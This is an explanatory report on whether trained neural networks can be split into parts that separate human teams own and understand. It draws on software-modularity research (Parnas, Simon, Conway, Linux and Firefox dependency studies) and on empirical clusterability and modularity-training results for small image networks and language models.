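# Are trained neural networks modular enough to divide among owners?

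## What dividing a system among owners requires

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a large array of numbers to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers, adjusting all of them a little at a time until the network does well on many examples. Engineers can then inspect every number in a language model and still not know why it produces one word rather than another. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explains that an ordinary program such as a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas the internal mechanisms of generative AI emerge without anyone designing them.

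Ordinary software can also be too large for one person to understand. Probably nobody could explain in full how a laptop starts up, from the firmware down to the individual logic gates. Laptops still work, and when one fails somebody can usually repair it, because different people can understand the firmware and the chip. Engineers call this arrangement modularity. A module is a part of a system with tight connections inside it and loose connections to the rest. An interface is everything that one part must receive from another, or that its designers must know about the other, for the part to work. An owner is a person, team or organisation that understands one part, may change it and is responsible for it.

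Whether a trained neural network can be divided among owners in the same way is an open question. Software is the place to start because engineers have debated for more than half a century what makes part of a program suitable for separate ownership, and they have measured how far real programs fall short of the proposed criteria.

### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

Any program can be divided into pieces, and Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked what makes one division better than another. He expected a good division to have three benefits: separate groups could build their modules with little communication, a group could change its module drastically without forcing changes on the others, and a newcomer could study the system one module at a time. He defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", so ownership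 was part of the definition.

Parnas's example is a small indexing program. It reads lines of text and makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "the cat sat" also yields "cat sat the" and "sat the cat". Then it prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, and Parnas used it as a stand-in for systems too large to print in a journal.

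He thought most programmers would divide this program by its steps. One module reads the lines into memory, another builds a table of the shifts, another sorts the table, another prints it, and a master module runs them in sequence. All of them work on the same tables in memory. In his alternative, each module hides one design decision. A line storage module holds the text and offers a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word of line nine. No other module depends on how the text is stored. The circular shifter offers similar functions, as if it held a complete list of shifted lines, but it may either store that list or work out each character on request. The alphabetiser returns the shift at a given place in alphabetical order, and the programmer who calls it cannot tell when the sorting happened.

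Parnas then listed decisions that the designers might well want to revise, and traced which modules each revision would touch.

| Decision under revision | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a memory word | Every module | Line storage |
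| Building an index of the shifts | Circular shift, alphabetiser, output | Circular shift |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

Each module in the division by steps has a name and a job. The division fails because the interface between the modules consists of table formats, which all the groups would have to design together. To understand the output module, a reader must also learn something about the input, shifting and sorting modules, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas concluded that such a system is comprehensible only as a whole. He believed that his own division avoids this problem, but he called that a subjective judgement and offered no measurement for it.

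A designer can also promise too much in an interface. Parnas identified this as a design error in his own shifter module. He had specified the order in which the shifts would appear, though no user of the module needed it, and this ruled out a version that produced the shifts already in alphabetical order.

Parnas's two divisions of the indexing program could use the same algorithms and data, and the assembled programs could be identical. The divisions would still differ in the representations people use to change, document and understand the system. For speed, Parnas even suggested a tool that would paste a module's routines directly into the code that uses them. The boundaries might then be hard to see in the running program, so engineers would also have to keep the modular description and a mapping between the two. This distinction matters more for neural networks than for indexing programs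 because training produces only the running program, without a modular description. Anyone who looks for modules in a trained network is either hoping that boundaries survive in the running program or trying to write the missing description afterwards, and success at one would not guarantee success at the other.

### Parts that are nearly independent

Software designers can choose to make modules. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, asked why so many systems that nobody designed, from cells to molecules, also consist of parts within parts. His answer begins with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches of 1,000 pieces and must put down their work whenever the telephone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart completely. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into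 a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted.

Suppose the telephone rings with a chance of one in a hundred for each piece added. Tempus then finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99^10, about nine times in ten. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, against one for Tempus, but an interruption costs him about five pieces' work against about a hundred. Simon multiplied the three ratios:

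(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000

Tempus takes roughly four thousand times as long to make each watch. By the same reasoning, the complex systems that had time to evolve are those made of stable subassemblies. Simon warned against treating the number as a serious biological estimate, and meant only to show how much depends on stable intermediate forms.

The parable fits neural networks poorly, even though nobody designs them in detail either. Training changes nearly every number in a network slightly at each step, and a half-trained network is already a complete network that works badly, so an interruption doesn't undo the work already done. The parable therefore gives little reason to expect subassemblies in a trained network, although it gives no reason to rule them out.

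Simon's account of what makes a good part applies better to neural networks. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In such a system, he said, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

Simon described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperature has evened out within each room but still differs between rooms, and after some days it is the same throughout the building. Simon put the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles into a matrix. When the cubicles are sorted by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the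 diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Once each room has settled, one temperature per room is enough to describe how the building behaves. The owner of one room would therefore need only one number from each neighbouring room.

Few possible systems have such a matrix, and the smaller the ε, the fewer qualify. Simon nevertheless held that such systems are common in nature, though he noted an exception in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption links strongly to almost all of them, so the rest of the economy looks nearly decomposable only when economists treat consumption separately. The kind of neural network behind today's language models also has a part that links strongly to almost all the others.

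Selection may also bias the evidence. Hugcis's notes on Simon's paper, *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, include the caveat that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people have. If so, the modular systems that fill the textbooks are partly the ones people managed to understand, and their number is weaker evidence of what an arbitrary complex system will be like.

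### Systems that copy their makers

Melvin Conway's *How Do Committees Invent?*, published in *Datamation* in April 1968, argues that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design that copies the organisation's own communication structure. If the teams that own two parts never talk, nobody will work out a delicate interface between those parts. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper on the grounds that Conway had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later named the idea "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

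The claim also means that, however a design team is organised, it cannot effectively pursue some designs, because the necessary paths of communication do not exist. Chidera (2022) quotes this point from the paper in *How do committees invent?*. Organising the team therefore already makes some of the design decisions.

Researchers later turned this into a testable claim, the "mirroring" hypothesis. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin set out to test it against real products in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*. According to the summary beside Softpanorama's copy of the 1968 article, a Harvard Business School team found strong evidence for the hypothesis, in that distributed teams tended to develop more modular products than teams working closely together.

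A company's software divides into pieces that roughly match its teams because the teams wrote the pieces. Conway's mechanism doesn't apply to the inside of a neural network, which no team writes, so it gives no reason to expect that whatever divisions training leaves there will match the ones an organisation would want. Somebody has to either build the match into the training or look for it afterwards.

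### How far real software meets the ideal

Some real programs partly meet this standard, and how closely they meet it can be measured. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) compares the Linux operating system, which volunteers developed in the open, with the web browser Mozilla, which began as a company's proprietary product. It represents each program as a square matrix, with a row and a column for every source file and a mark wherever one file depends on another.

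Counting only direct dependencies understates how many files a change can affect. If file A calls file B, and B calls file C, then a change to C may break A. Propagation cost is the share of cells in the matrix that are filled when both direct and indirect dependencies are marked. Suppose there are four files, where A calls B, B calls C and D stands alone. Leaving aside each file's dependence on itself, the direct calls fill two of the sixteen cells and the indirect dependency of A on C fills a third, so the propagation cost is 3/16, or about 19 per cent. A low value means that an owner can change a typical file and expect the change to affect few others.

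MacCormack and colleagues found that the first version of Mozilla was much less modular than Linux. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser specifically to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than both the first version and Linux. The researchers called their results exploratory. The results are consistent with the idea that different organisations produce different structures, but they also show that a deliberate effort can make a less modular design more modular, at least where people have the source code and can rewrite it.

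Modularity also has to be maintained. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (Almossawi, 2013) applied the same kind of analysis to Mozilla's Firefox browser. A change to a randomly selected file could directly affect 10 other files on average and indirectly affect more than 2,300. About 21 per cent of the files were highly interconnected, a share that had risen significantly after version 3.0, though Firefox still worked and people maintained it. Direct dependencies fell during the period while propagation cost held steady, so counting only direct dependencies would have suggested more improvement than there was. Konrad Hinsen writes that the architecture Simon described is uncommon in software and that today's development tools do not seem to support it.

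*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied ownership at Microsoft by examining who had contributed to the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 and how often those components failed. It measured contributions by the number of changes a developer made to a component, regardless of how many lines each change contained. A major contributor made at least 5 per cent of the changes to a component and a minor contributor made fewer, according to Software Archeology @ RIT's *Week 8 Status* (2015).

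In both versions of Windows, the number of low-expertise contributors and the top owner's share of the work were related to faults before release and failures after it. Components without a clear owner were more likely to have defects. When Bird and colleagues removed the low-expertise contributions from their data, they could predict defects from contribution records much less accurately. Many minor contributors to one component are major contributors to another that depends on it, so at least some of the interference seems to come from developers who needed a change in a component their own code relies on.

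Researchers disagree about how widely the link between clear ownership and fewer faults holds. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) reports the link in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and Firefox, but its strength depends on the development process. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later replication study at Microsoft, cites work on open-source programs by Foucault and colleagues that cast doubt on the general idea that ownership affects quality. These findings are also correlations, and many developers may work on a component because it is troublesome. A modest reading is that clear ownership goes with fewer faults in at least some large commercial software.

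### The proposal for networks, and a dispute about it

The proposal for neural networks is to divide a trained model into parts and assign each part to people who study it until they can explain and predict what it does. They would then publish a short description of their part for everybody else to rely on. Many people would understand the model between them, as they do a laptop, without anyone needing to understand the whole. Some researchers have already tried to cut trained networks into software-style modules, one for each function.

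The proposal presupposes that the network has suitable parts. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an online essay on interpretability (the study of how networks arrive at their outputs), argues that it must. In its example, a customer can supply resources and an artist can make any of a large number of sculptures. To get the sculpture she wants, the customer has to send a message that identifies it, and the artist needs a fixed rule for turning messages into sculptures. If there are too many sculptures to number, the message will break down into components, such as how many figures there are and what expression each face has. The result is a data format in which each component has to mean the same thing in every message, or the trade will fail.

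The essay argues that two specialised modules inside a network, like the customer and the artist, must exchange messages in a consistent format if they cooperate. It suggests that such modules might include a store of knowledge about the world, a general-purpose planner, and a set of habits triggered by particular contexts. A researcher who worked out the format used between two modules could read every message in that channel. Editing the channel should also have few side effects, because it exists to carry information between those two modules.

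The story of the customer and the artist shows only that a network has interfaces if it has specialised modules that cooperate. To argue that such modules exist, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* relies on an analogy with software, which supposedly always has modules, and on the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture that the world has a high-level structure which very different learners would all pick up. At least one connection on the essay's list would also probably have no common format, because each habit would come to draw on the store of knowledge in its own way.

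A reader disputed the premise of the analogy in the comments, doubting that working software needs clear module boundaries. He had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the component that stores data for the widely used database MySQL. His example was a function that probably works correctly even though it is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables. It runs in the inner loop of almost every query. He suggested that over 20 years of optimisation, the easiest local fix was usually to reuse an existing variable or a combination of two. He speculated that training would do the same, and that a network will come to use any connection from one neuron to another as soon as it supplies something useful, unless the architecture forbids that connection.

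Another commenter was not persuaded, arguing that even 1,500 lines are a small part of the codebase, so the function's existence already implies some modularity one level up. Comments divide the function into five phases, and putting those boundaries at random line numbers would be objectively worse. The conditions that looked tangled combine perhaps four to eight terms, while truly non-modular code would use a large fraction of all the variables in scope. He acknowledged that the two of them might mean different things by "modularity", and that nobody yet has a good definition of how to identify a program's natural parts.

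The second commenter has the better case on the broad question, since a 1,500-line function with five phases does have structure. But that structure is not enough to divide ownership, because five teams that each owned one phase and shared hundreds of variables would have the same problem as Parnas's division by steps. The phases are also visible because programmers marked them with comments, which neural networks lack. Experiments can test the InnoDB reader's speculation about training.

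### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. A simple function then turns the sum into the output, often by replacing negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.5, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Because this is positive, the function leaves it unchanged and the neuron outputs 0.5. That output is the neuron's activation for this input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the input. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and in a simple network each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

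Large language models mostly follow a more elaborate design, the transformer. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token it carries along a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer has two components that work on it. Attention moves information between tokens: for every token, it calculates how much to draw from each of the tokens before it, and mixes in what it finds there. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately, and this is where most of the neurons are. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of one layer is

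x → x + Attention(x), and then x → x + FeedForward(x),

where x stands for the residual stream. Both components read the stream and add their result back into it.

Because the components only add to the stream, what layer 3 writes can still be there for layer 30 to use. The stream is therefore a channel that all layers read and write, with much the same role as the shared tables in Parnas's division by steps and consumption in Simon's economy. Layers are easy to see on a diagram, but they are processing steps, so dividing a transformer among owners by layer would be the flowchart cut that Parnas warned against. An owner who changed how layer 3 writes to the stream could disrupt every layer above it.

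In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model, or MoE model, replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router. For each token the router calculates a score for every expert, and the layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum,

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

in which Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from the input x, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert that does not run. With eight experts, two of them active, the router might give expert 3 a weight of 0.7 and expert 7 a weight of 0.3. Then y = 0.7 E₃(x) + 0.3 E₇(x), and the other six do no work on this token. An expert has walls that an engineer drew, which is more than a dense model offers. The name suggests a specialist in some subject, but nothing in the formula makes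 it one.

### Four tests for an ownable part

The four tests below are this report's own. They draw on the works above, none of which contains a checklist for a part that somebody could own. Another author could reasonably choose different criteria.

Each part needs a *clear boundary*, so that someone can list the neurons, weights or experts that belong to it and a colleague who repeats the procedure gets much the same list. This requirement follows from Parnas's definition of a module as an assignment of responsibility, since nobody can be responsible for a part whose extent is unknown. It is especially difficult to meet in neural networks because one neuron may serve several unrelated purposes, an effect called superposition, and would then belong on several lists.

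The part needs a *narrow interface*. Little passes between it and the rest of the system compared with what goes on inside it, and other owners can work from a short description of the part. Simon's single thermometer per room is the ideal case. Propagation cost measures roughly the opposite, how far each part reaches into the others.

*Separate explanation* means that the owner can correctly say what the part does without first explaining the rest of the network. Parnas's output module failed this requirement. A narrow interface helps but may not be enough. A commenter on the internal-interfaces essay points out that people can follow a description only if it uses human concepts, and that a narrow channel could still carry something for which people have no concept. The commenter hoped for a proof that narrow interfaces are also understandable to people, but until one exists, the two properties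 need separate tests.

*Separate change* means that the owner can alter, retrain or remove the part, and the effects elsewhere are either small or of a kind the owner could have predicted. Predictability matters more than size. Removing the line storage module from Parnas's program would stop the whole program from working, but every programmer on the project could have predicted that. A change that improves the part but unexpectedly breaks an unrelated module is worse for the owner.

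A part can pass one test and fail another. The division by steps gives each module a clear boundary but fails on the interface, the explanation and most of the changes in Parnas's list. Parts can also pass a test to different degrees, as Firefox shows.

Ablation, one of two measuring tools that recur in research on networks, means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what breaks. It mostly tests whether one part can be changed separately from the rest. A researcher might set the outputs of fifty neurons to zero, or hold them at their average value, which disturbs later layers less, and then run the network on a range of tasks. If those neurons form a part that does arithmetic, the network should get worse at arithmetic but not at translation. A drop in arithmetic performance is weak evidence of such a part unless the researcher also tested translation.

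The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. It ranges from 0, when the sets share nothing, to 1, when they are identical.

- Neurons active on legal text: {1, 2, 3, 4}. Neurons active on medical text: {3, 4, 5, 6}.
- They share 2 neurons out of 6 in the union, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Whether an overlap of 0.33 is large depends on the size of the sets relative to the whole network. If two sets of 100 neurons are drawn at random from 1,000, they will share about 10 neurons out of a union of about 190, an overlap of roughly 0.05, so 0.33 would be well above chance. But two random sets of 500 from the same network will share about 250 out of a union of about 750, which is an overlap of 0.33 by chance alone.

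## Do the neurons of small networks fall into separate clusters?

The InnoDB reader speculated that training uses any connection that helps. If he is right, strong connections should cross the boundary wherever anyone tries to divide a trained network. Simon's building suggests instead that the neurons can be sorted into a few groups, with most of the strong weights connecting neurons in the same group. Daniel Filan and his colleagues tested which description fits better, first in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and then in two papers that replaced it. Other researchers had already sorted neurons into groups, but according to *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), none of them had compared networks trained in different ways or checked whether training produces more grouping than chance would.

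Clusterability is how well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. Most of the networks tested had four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each and about 400,000 weights, and they classified images 28 pixels wide. The results are several years old and come from networks much smaller than current language models, but no later work has replaced them as a starting point.

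### From a network to a score

The method represents the network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron, input pixel and output is a point. A line joins two points in neighbouring layers if there is a weight between them, and the line's strength is the weight's absolute value. A weight of −0.8 counts as much as one of 0.8, because a neuron can influence another by suppressing it. The method doesn't use the training images to build the graph, so the graph shows how neurons are connected but not how active they are on any image.

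The next step is to cut the graph into a chosen number of groups, k. There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the researchers used an approximate method called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of line strengths between every pair of neurons, and D a matrix that has each neuron's total line strength on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm takes the matrix

L = D⁻¹(D − A)

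and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each of these eigenvectors assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. If a network consisted of two halves with no connection between them, for example, one such vector could assign 1 to every neuron in the first half and 0 to every neuron in the second. Together the k vectors give each neuron k coordinates, and a standard routine, k-means, sorts the neurons into k groups of near neighbours.

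The normalised cut, or n-cut, then scores the division. For each cluster it divides the weight that leaves the cluster by the cluster's total weight, and it adds up the results:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving cluster i) / (total weight of cluster i)

The total adds up the weights of the connections attached to each neuron in the cluster, so it counts an internal connection twice, once at each end, and a connection that leaves the cluster once. Suppose two clusters each have an internal weight of 4, with a weight of 1 between them. Each total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22. If the internal weights are 2 each and the weight between the clusters is 5, each total is still 9, but the n-cut rises to 5/9 + 5/9 = 1.11.

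Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's weight that crosses its boundary. That share is 11 per cent in the first example and 56 per cent in the second. It is a rough measure of how wide the interface is, and serves much the same purpose for a network as propagation cost does for source code.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

The 2020 study trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The researchers then pruned each network, deleting weights in stages while training continued, until a tenth of them remained. They pruned the networks because pressure to limit connections may explain why biological systems are modular. They repeated the experiment with dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen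 neurons at each step.

Any network whose weights differ in size will show some grouping. To measure how much, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network, repeating this 320 times for each trained network. Shuffling preserves the number and sizes of the weights but not their arrangement. The table shows the results for four clusters, and its last column is calculated from the n-cuts.

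| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight crossing a boundary, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 50% |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 52% |
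| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 46% |

Most of the networks are more clusterable than chance, but five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of new images correctly. The networks trained with dropout were no more accurate, yet nearly all of them were more clusterable than their shuffles.

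Pruning reliably lowered the n-cut, but mostly because it leaves fewer weights. Untrained networks with random weights score between 2.3 and 2.45. Shuffled versions of the pruned MNIST networks score 2.04, and the trained networks score only 0.04 lower than that. With dropout, the difference between trained and shuffled networks is 0.20. The researchers had reason to expect dropout to have the opposite effect, since a neuron that cannot rely on any one input should spread its connections widely.

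### Relative and absolute clusterability

In the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues call a network clusterable in the relative sense if its n-cut is lower than when its weights are shuffled, and in the absolute sense if its n-cut is low. Relative clusterability is evidence that training arranges weights in groups. An owner needs absolute clusterability, because the owner may have to know about every connection that crosses the boundary, even if chance would have produced more of them. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that its trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The last column of the table supports this, showing that around half of the weight attached to an average cluster is on connections that leave the cluster.

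Dividing a network among more owners makes the interfaces between their parts wider. The 2021 paper used 12 clusters, and its five digit networks trained with both dropout and pruning had an average n-cut of 8.35. Each had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions, but about 70 per cent of an average cluster's weight still crossed its boundary.

The two properties can also move in opposite directions. An L1 penalty, which pushes down the total size of a network's weights, reduced the n-cut of unpruned digit networks from 10.02 to 9.06. The networks therefore became more clusterable in absolute terms, but they became far less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, which scored 6.50.

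Even a network with a low n-cut may not have useful parts. When the pruned networks were divided into only two clusters, their n-cut was between 0.31 and 0.33, which means that only about 16 per cent of the weight crossed the boundary. But no network did better than its shuffled versions in that test. The algorithm probably cut the networks between two layers, which would be Parnas's division by steps. If the weights are equally large on average in every layer, a cut between the first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34, regardless of how training has arranged the weights.

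The same effect may make deep networks look more modular than they are, since they have many more layers than clusters. Filan and colleagues tested six large image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 per cent of its shuffled versions, but often only slightly lower. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91 for 12 clusters, which corresponds to 24 per cent of the weight crossing between clusters. Its shuffled versions averaged 2.94. The researchers attribute the low score to the network's modular architecture, which seems right because shuffling the weights hardly changes the score.

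Results were weaker for mid-sized convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Pruning did not make the smallest of them more clusterable than chance. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was usually more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself only when the researchers combined pruning with dropout.

### What produces the grouping

Training seems to create clusters only when the network learns something, even if it learns only meaningless labels. In the 2020 study, networks trained on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels could not learn anything and ended up no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and after pruning, all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles.

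One possible explanation is that separate parts of the network work on separate parts of the problem. Filan and colleagues tested this with pictures that contained two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the answer was that digit. In the other, the digits were independent and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process each half alone before combining the results. After pruning, all five networks trained on the second task were more clustered than their shuffled versions, compared with three of five on the first. But the n-cuts were lower on the second task only for digits, and were higher for pictures of clothing.

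A test with mixed data matters more for ownership. If networks develop separate regions for different kinds of input, a network trained on two kinds should be more clusterable than one trained on either alone. The researchers mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines and 7.96 for the mixture. The mixture also fell between the two when digits and lines had no answers in common. The line pictures are artificial, as the paper acknowledges, so this is weak evidence about networks in general, but it counts against the hope that a network trained on two subjects will divide into one part for each.

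### Whether the clusters have jobs

The evidence so far concerns wiring, but a cluster of strongly connected neurons is of little use to an owner unless someone can describe what it does. The 2020 study made a first attempt to find out what clusters do by ablation. The researchers divided one clothing network into ten clusters and split each cluster by layer. They then disabled each piece in turn and compared the loss of accuracy with that from disabling 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer. Some pieces were clearly important, since disabling one reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of the random sets did. Many others were too small to count or had little effect.

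The researchers also disabled pieces in pairs. If losing an early piece no longer matters once a later piece is gone, the early piece probably sends all its information to the later one. They used these results to draw a tentative map of which pieces depend on which, and pieces in the same cluster appeared to pass information to each other. They cautioned that they had learned almost nothing about the specific function of any cluster.

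Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, automated the search for function in pieces of a network. For each piece, they measured importance (how much accuracy falls when it is disabled) and coherence (to what extent its neurons respond to the same thing), and compared the results with those for 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They tested networks ranging from small digit classifiers to ImageNet models.

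Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster often was not. In one ImageNet model, disabling an average cluster did roughly one and a half times as much damage as disabling a random group of neurons. In a CIFAR-10 model whose clusters were found by the same method, it did only about half as much damage as disabling a random group. A few clusters in the CIFAR-10 model matter a great deal, but most matter less than a random group.

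The neurons of a piece tend to respond to related visual features, but they do not tend to specialize in the same classes. The researchers generated images by computer to excite all the neurons of a piece at once. In the ImageNet models, these images excited the pieces about 10 to 20 per cent more strongly than comparable images excited random groups, and in some CIFAR-10 clusterings the advantage was about twofold. Hod and colleagues also measured whether disabling a piece hurt some classes more than others. In every network they tested this way, the effect of disabling a piece was, on average, less specific to particular classes than the effect of disabling a random group. A company therefore could not use these clusters to assign the recognition of ships to one team and the recognition of trucks to another.

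Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups of neurons worth studying. It doesn't identify what a group does or how groups relate to each other, so someone would still have to write the separate explanation that an owner needs.

### Two sensible procedures, two different divisions

A neuron's function can mean either what activates it or what effect it has on the network's output. Suppose that two neurons both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, but one pushes the network towards the answer 8 and the other towards 6. They belong together under the first meaning but not the second. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call these the upstream and downstream views and test whether they lead to the same clusters.

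The researchers trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that learned the task adequately. For each layer, they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in several ways. Upstream measures included whether two neurons rise and fall together across images, and whether they respond similarly to small changes in the same pixels. Downstream measures included whether small changes in the two neurons change the network's outputs in the same way. They then grouped the neurons so that similarity was high within groups and low between them.

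Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did downstream measures. But the two families agreed little with each other, even in the same layer of the same network. Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to broadly agree. Training reduced the disagreement only slightly, and much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

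The choice of clustering procedure is a serious problem for the test of a clear boundary. A colleague who repeats the same procedure may well get much the same list, but nothing in the network determines whether the procedure should be upstream or downstream. An owner has a stake in both, because upstream clustering groups neurons that need the same inputs, and downstream clustering groups neurons whose faults will show up in the same outputs. Hod and colleagues found that clusterings based on weights and clusterings based on activity scored about equally well, but two divisions with similar scores can still group different neurons together.

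In the same experiments, dropout raised the networks' clusterability more than any other method did, without much changing the number of clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies of each other, perhaps so that a copy can take over when one is switched off. They suggest this may also explain the results of Filan and colleagues. If so, the best scores in the table above partly reflect spare copies, which have little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. An owner who disabled one neuron in such a group might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the neuron did nothing.

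### Training a network to form clusters

Ordinary training leaves wide interfaces between clusters, so researchers have tried to train networks with narrower ones. In 2021, Filan and colleagues found a method that needs little computation. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten labels at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6, and strengthened the weights between neurons with the same label to compensate. Pruned digit networks that started this way finished with an n-cut of 5.75 for 12 clusters, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, and were no less accurate. However, 48 per cent of an average cluster's weight was still in connections to other clusters, and the method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

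Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, instead applied pressure throughout training, with a penalty for what they called enmeshment. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, developed the idea and tried it on language models. They define the clusterability C of a layer as the sum of its squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all its squared weights. A random division into k equal clusters gives 1/k, and complete separation gives 1. Training then minimises

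loss = prediction error − λC,

where λ sets how much separation is worth compared with accuracy. The researchers did not look for natural clusters first. They simply divided the neurons of a layer into equal blocks, usually four, and let training adapt to the blocks. Starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting advantage.

The pressure raised the clusterability of Pythia-70m, a small language model, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters after two passes through the fine-tuning data. The starting value was about what a random division would give. With eight clusters, clusterability rose from 0.12 to 0.95. Many weak connections between clusters could remain even at 0.97, because clusterability squares the weights, which makes small ones count for very little. If a cluster has one internal weight of 1 and ten weights of 0.1 that lead outside, C is 1/1.1, or 0.91, but a third of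 the cluster's weight crosses the boundary by the measure that Filan and colleagues used.

The effect on accuracy varied. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic perfectly, with every component completely separated. For GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the researchers raised the clusterability of individual layers only as far as they could without hurting performance. They report no overall loss for the models and tasks they investigated, but in their own results, a version of Google's Gemma with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, did worse when they trained it to be modular. In theory, separation also limits what a layer can represent, because neurons in different clusters cannot combine and so form far fewer distinct patterns. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge this limit but count it partly as a benefit, because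 it leaves researchers less to search through.

The clearest gain was in the size of circuits, the sets of connections that carry out one behaviour. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers kept removing connections while the network could still recognise a given class, then counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average, so the modular network's circuits were about 38 per cent smaller. The researchers counted only 1,024 connections between clusters among the network's 271,424 parameters, so removing those connections cannot directly explain the difference, and the remaining connections must also be organised differently.

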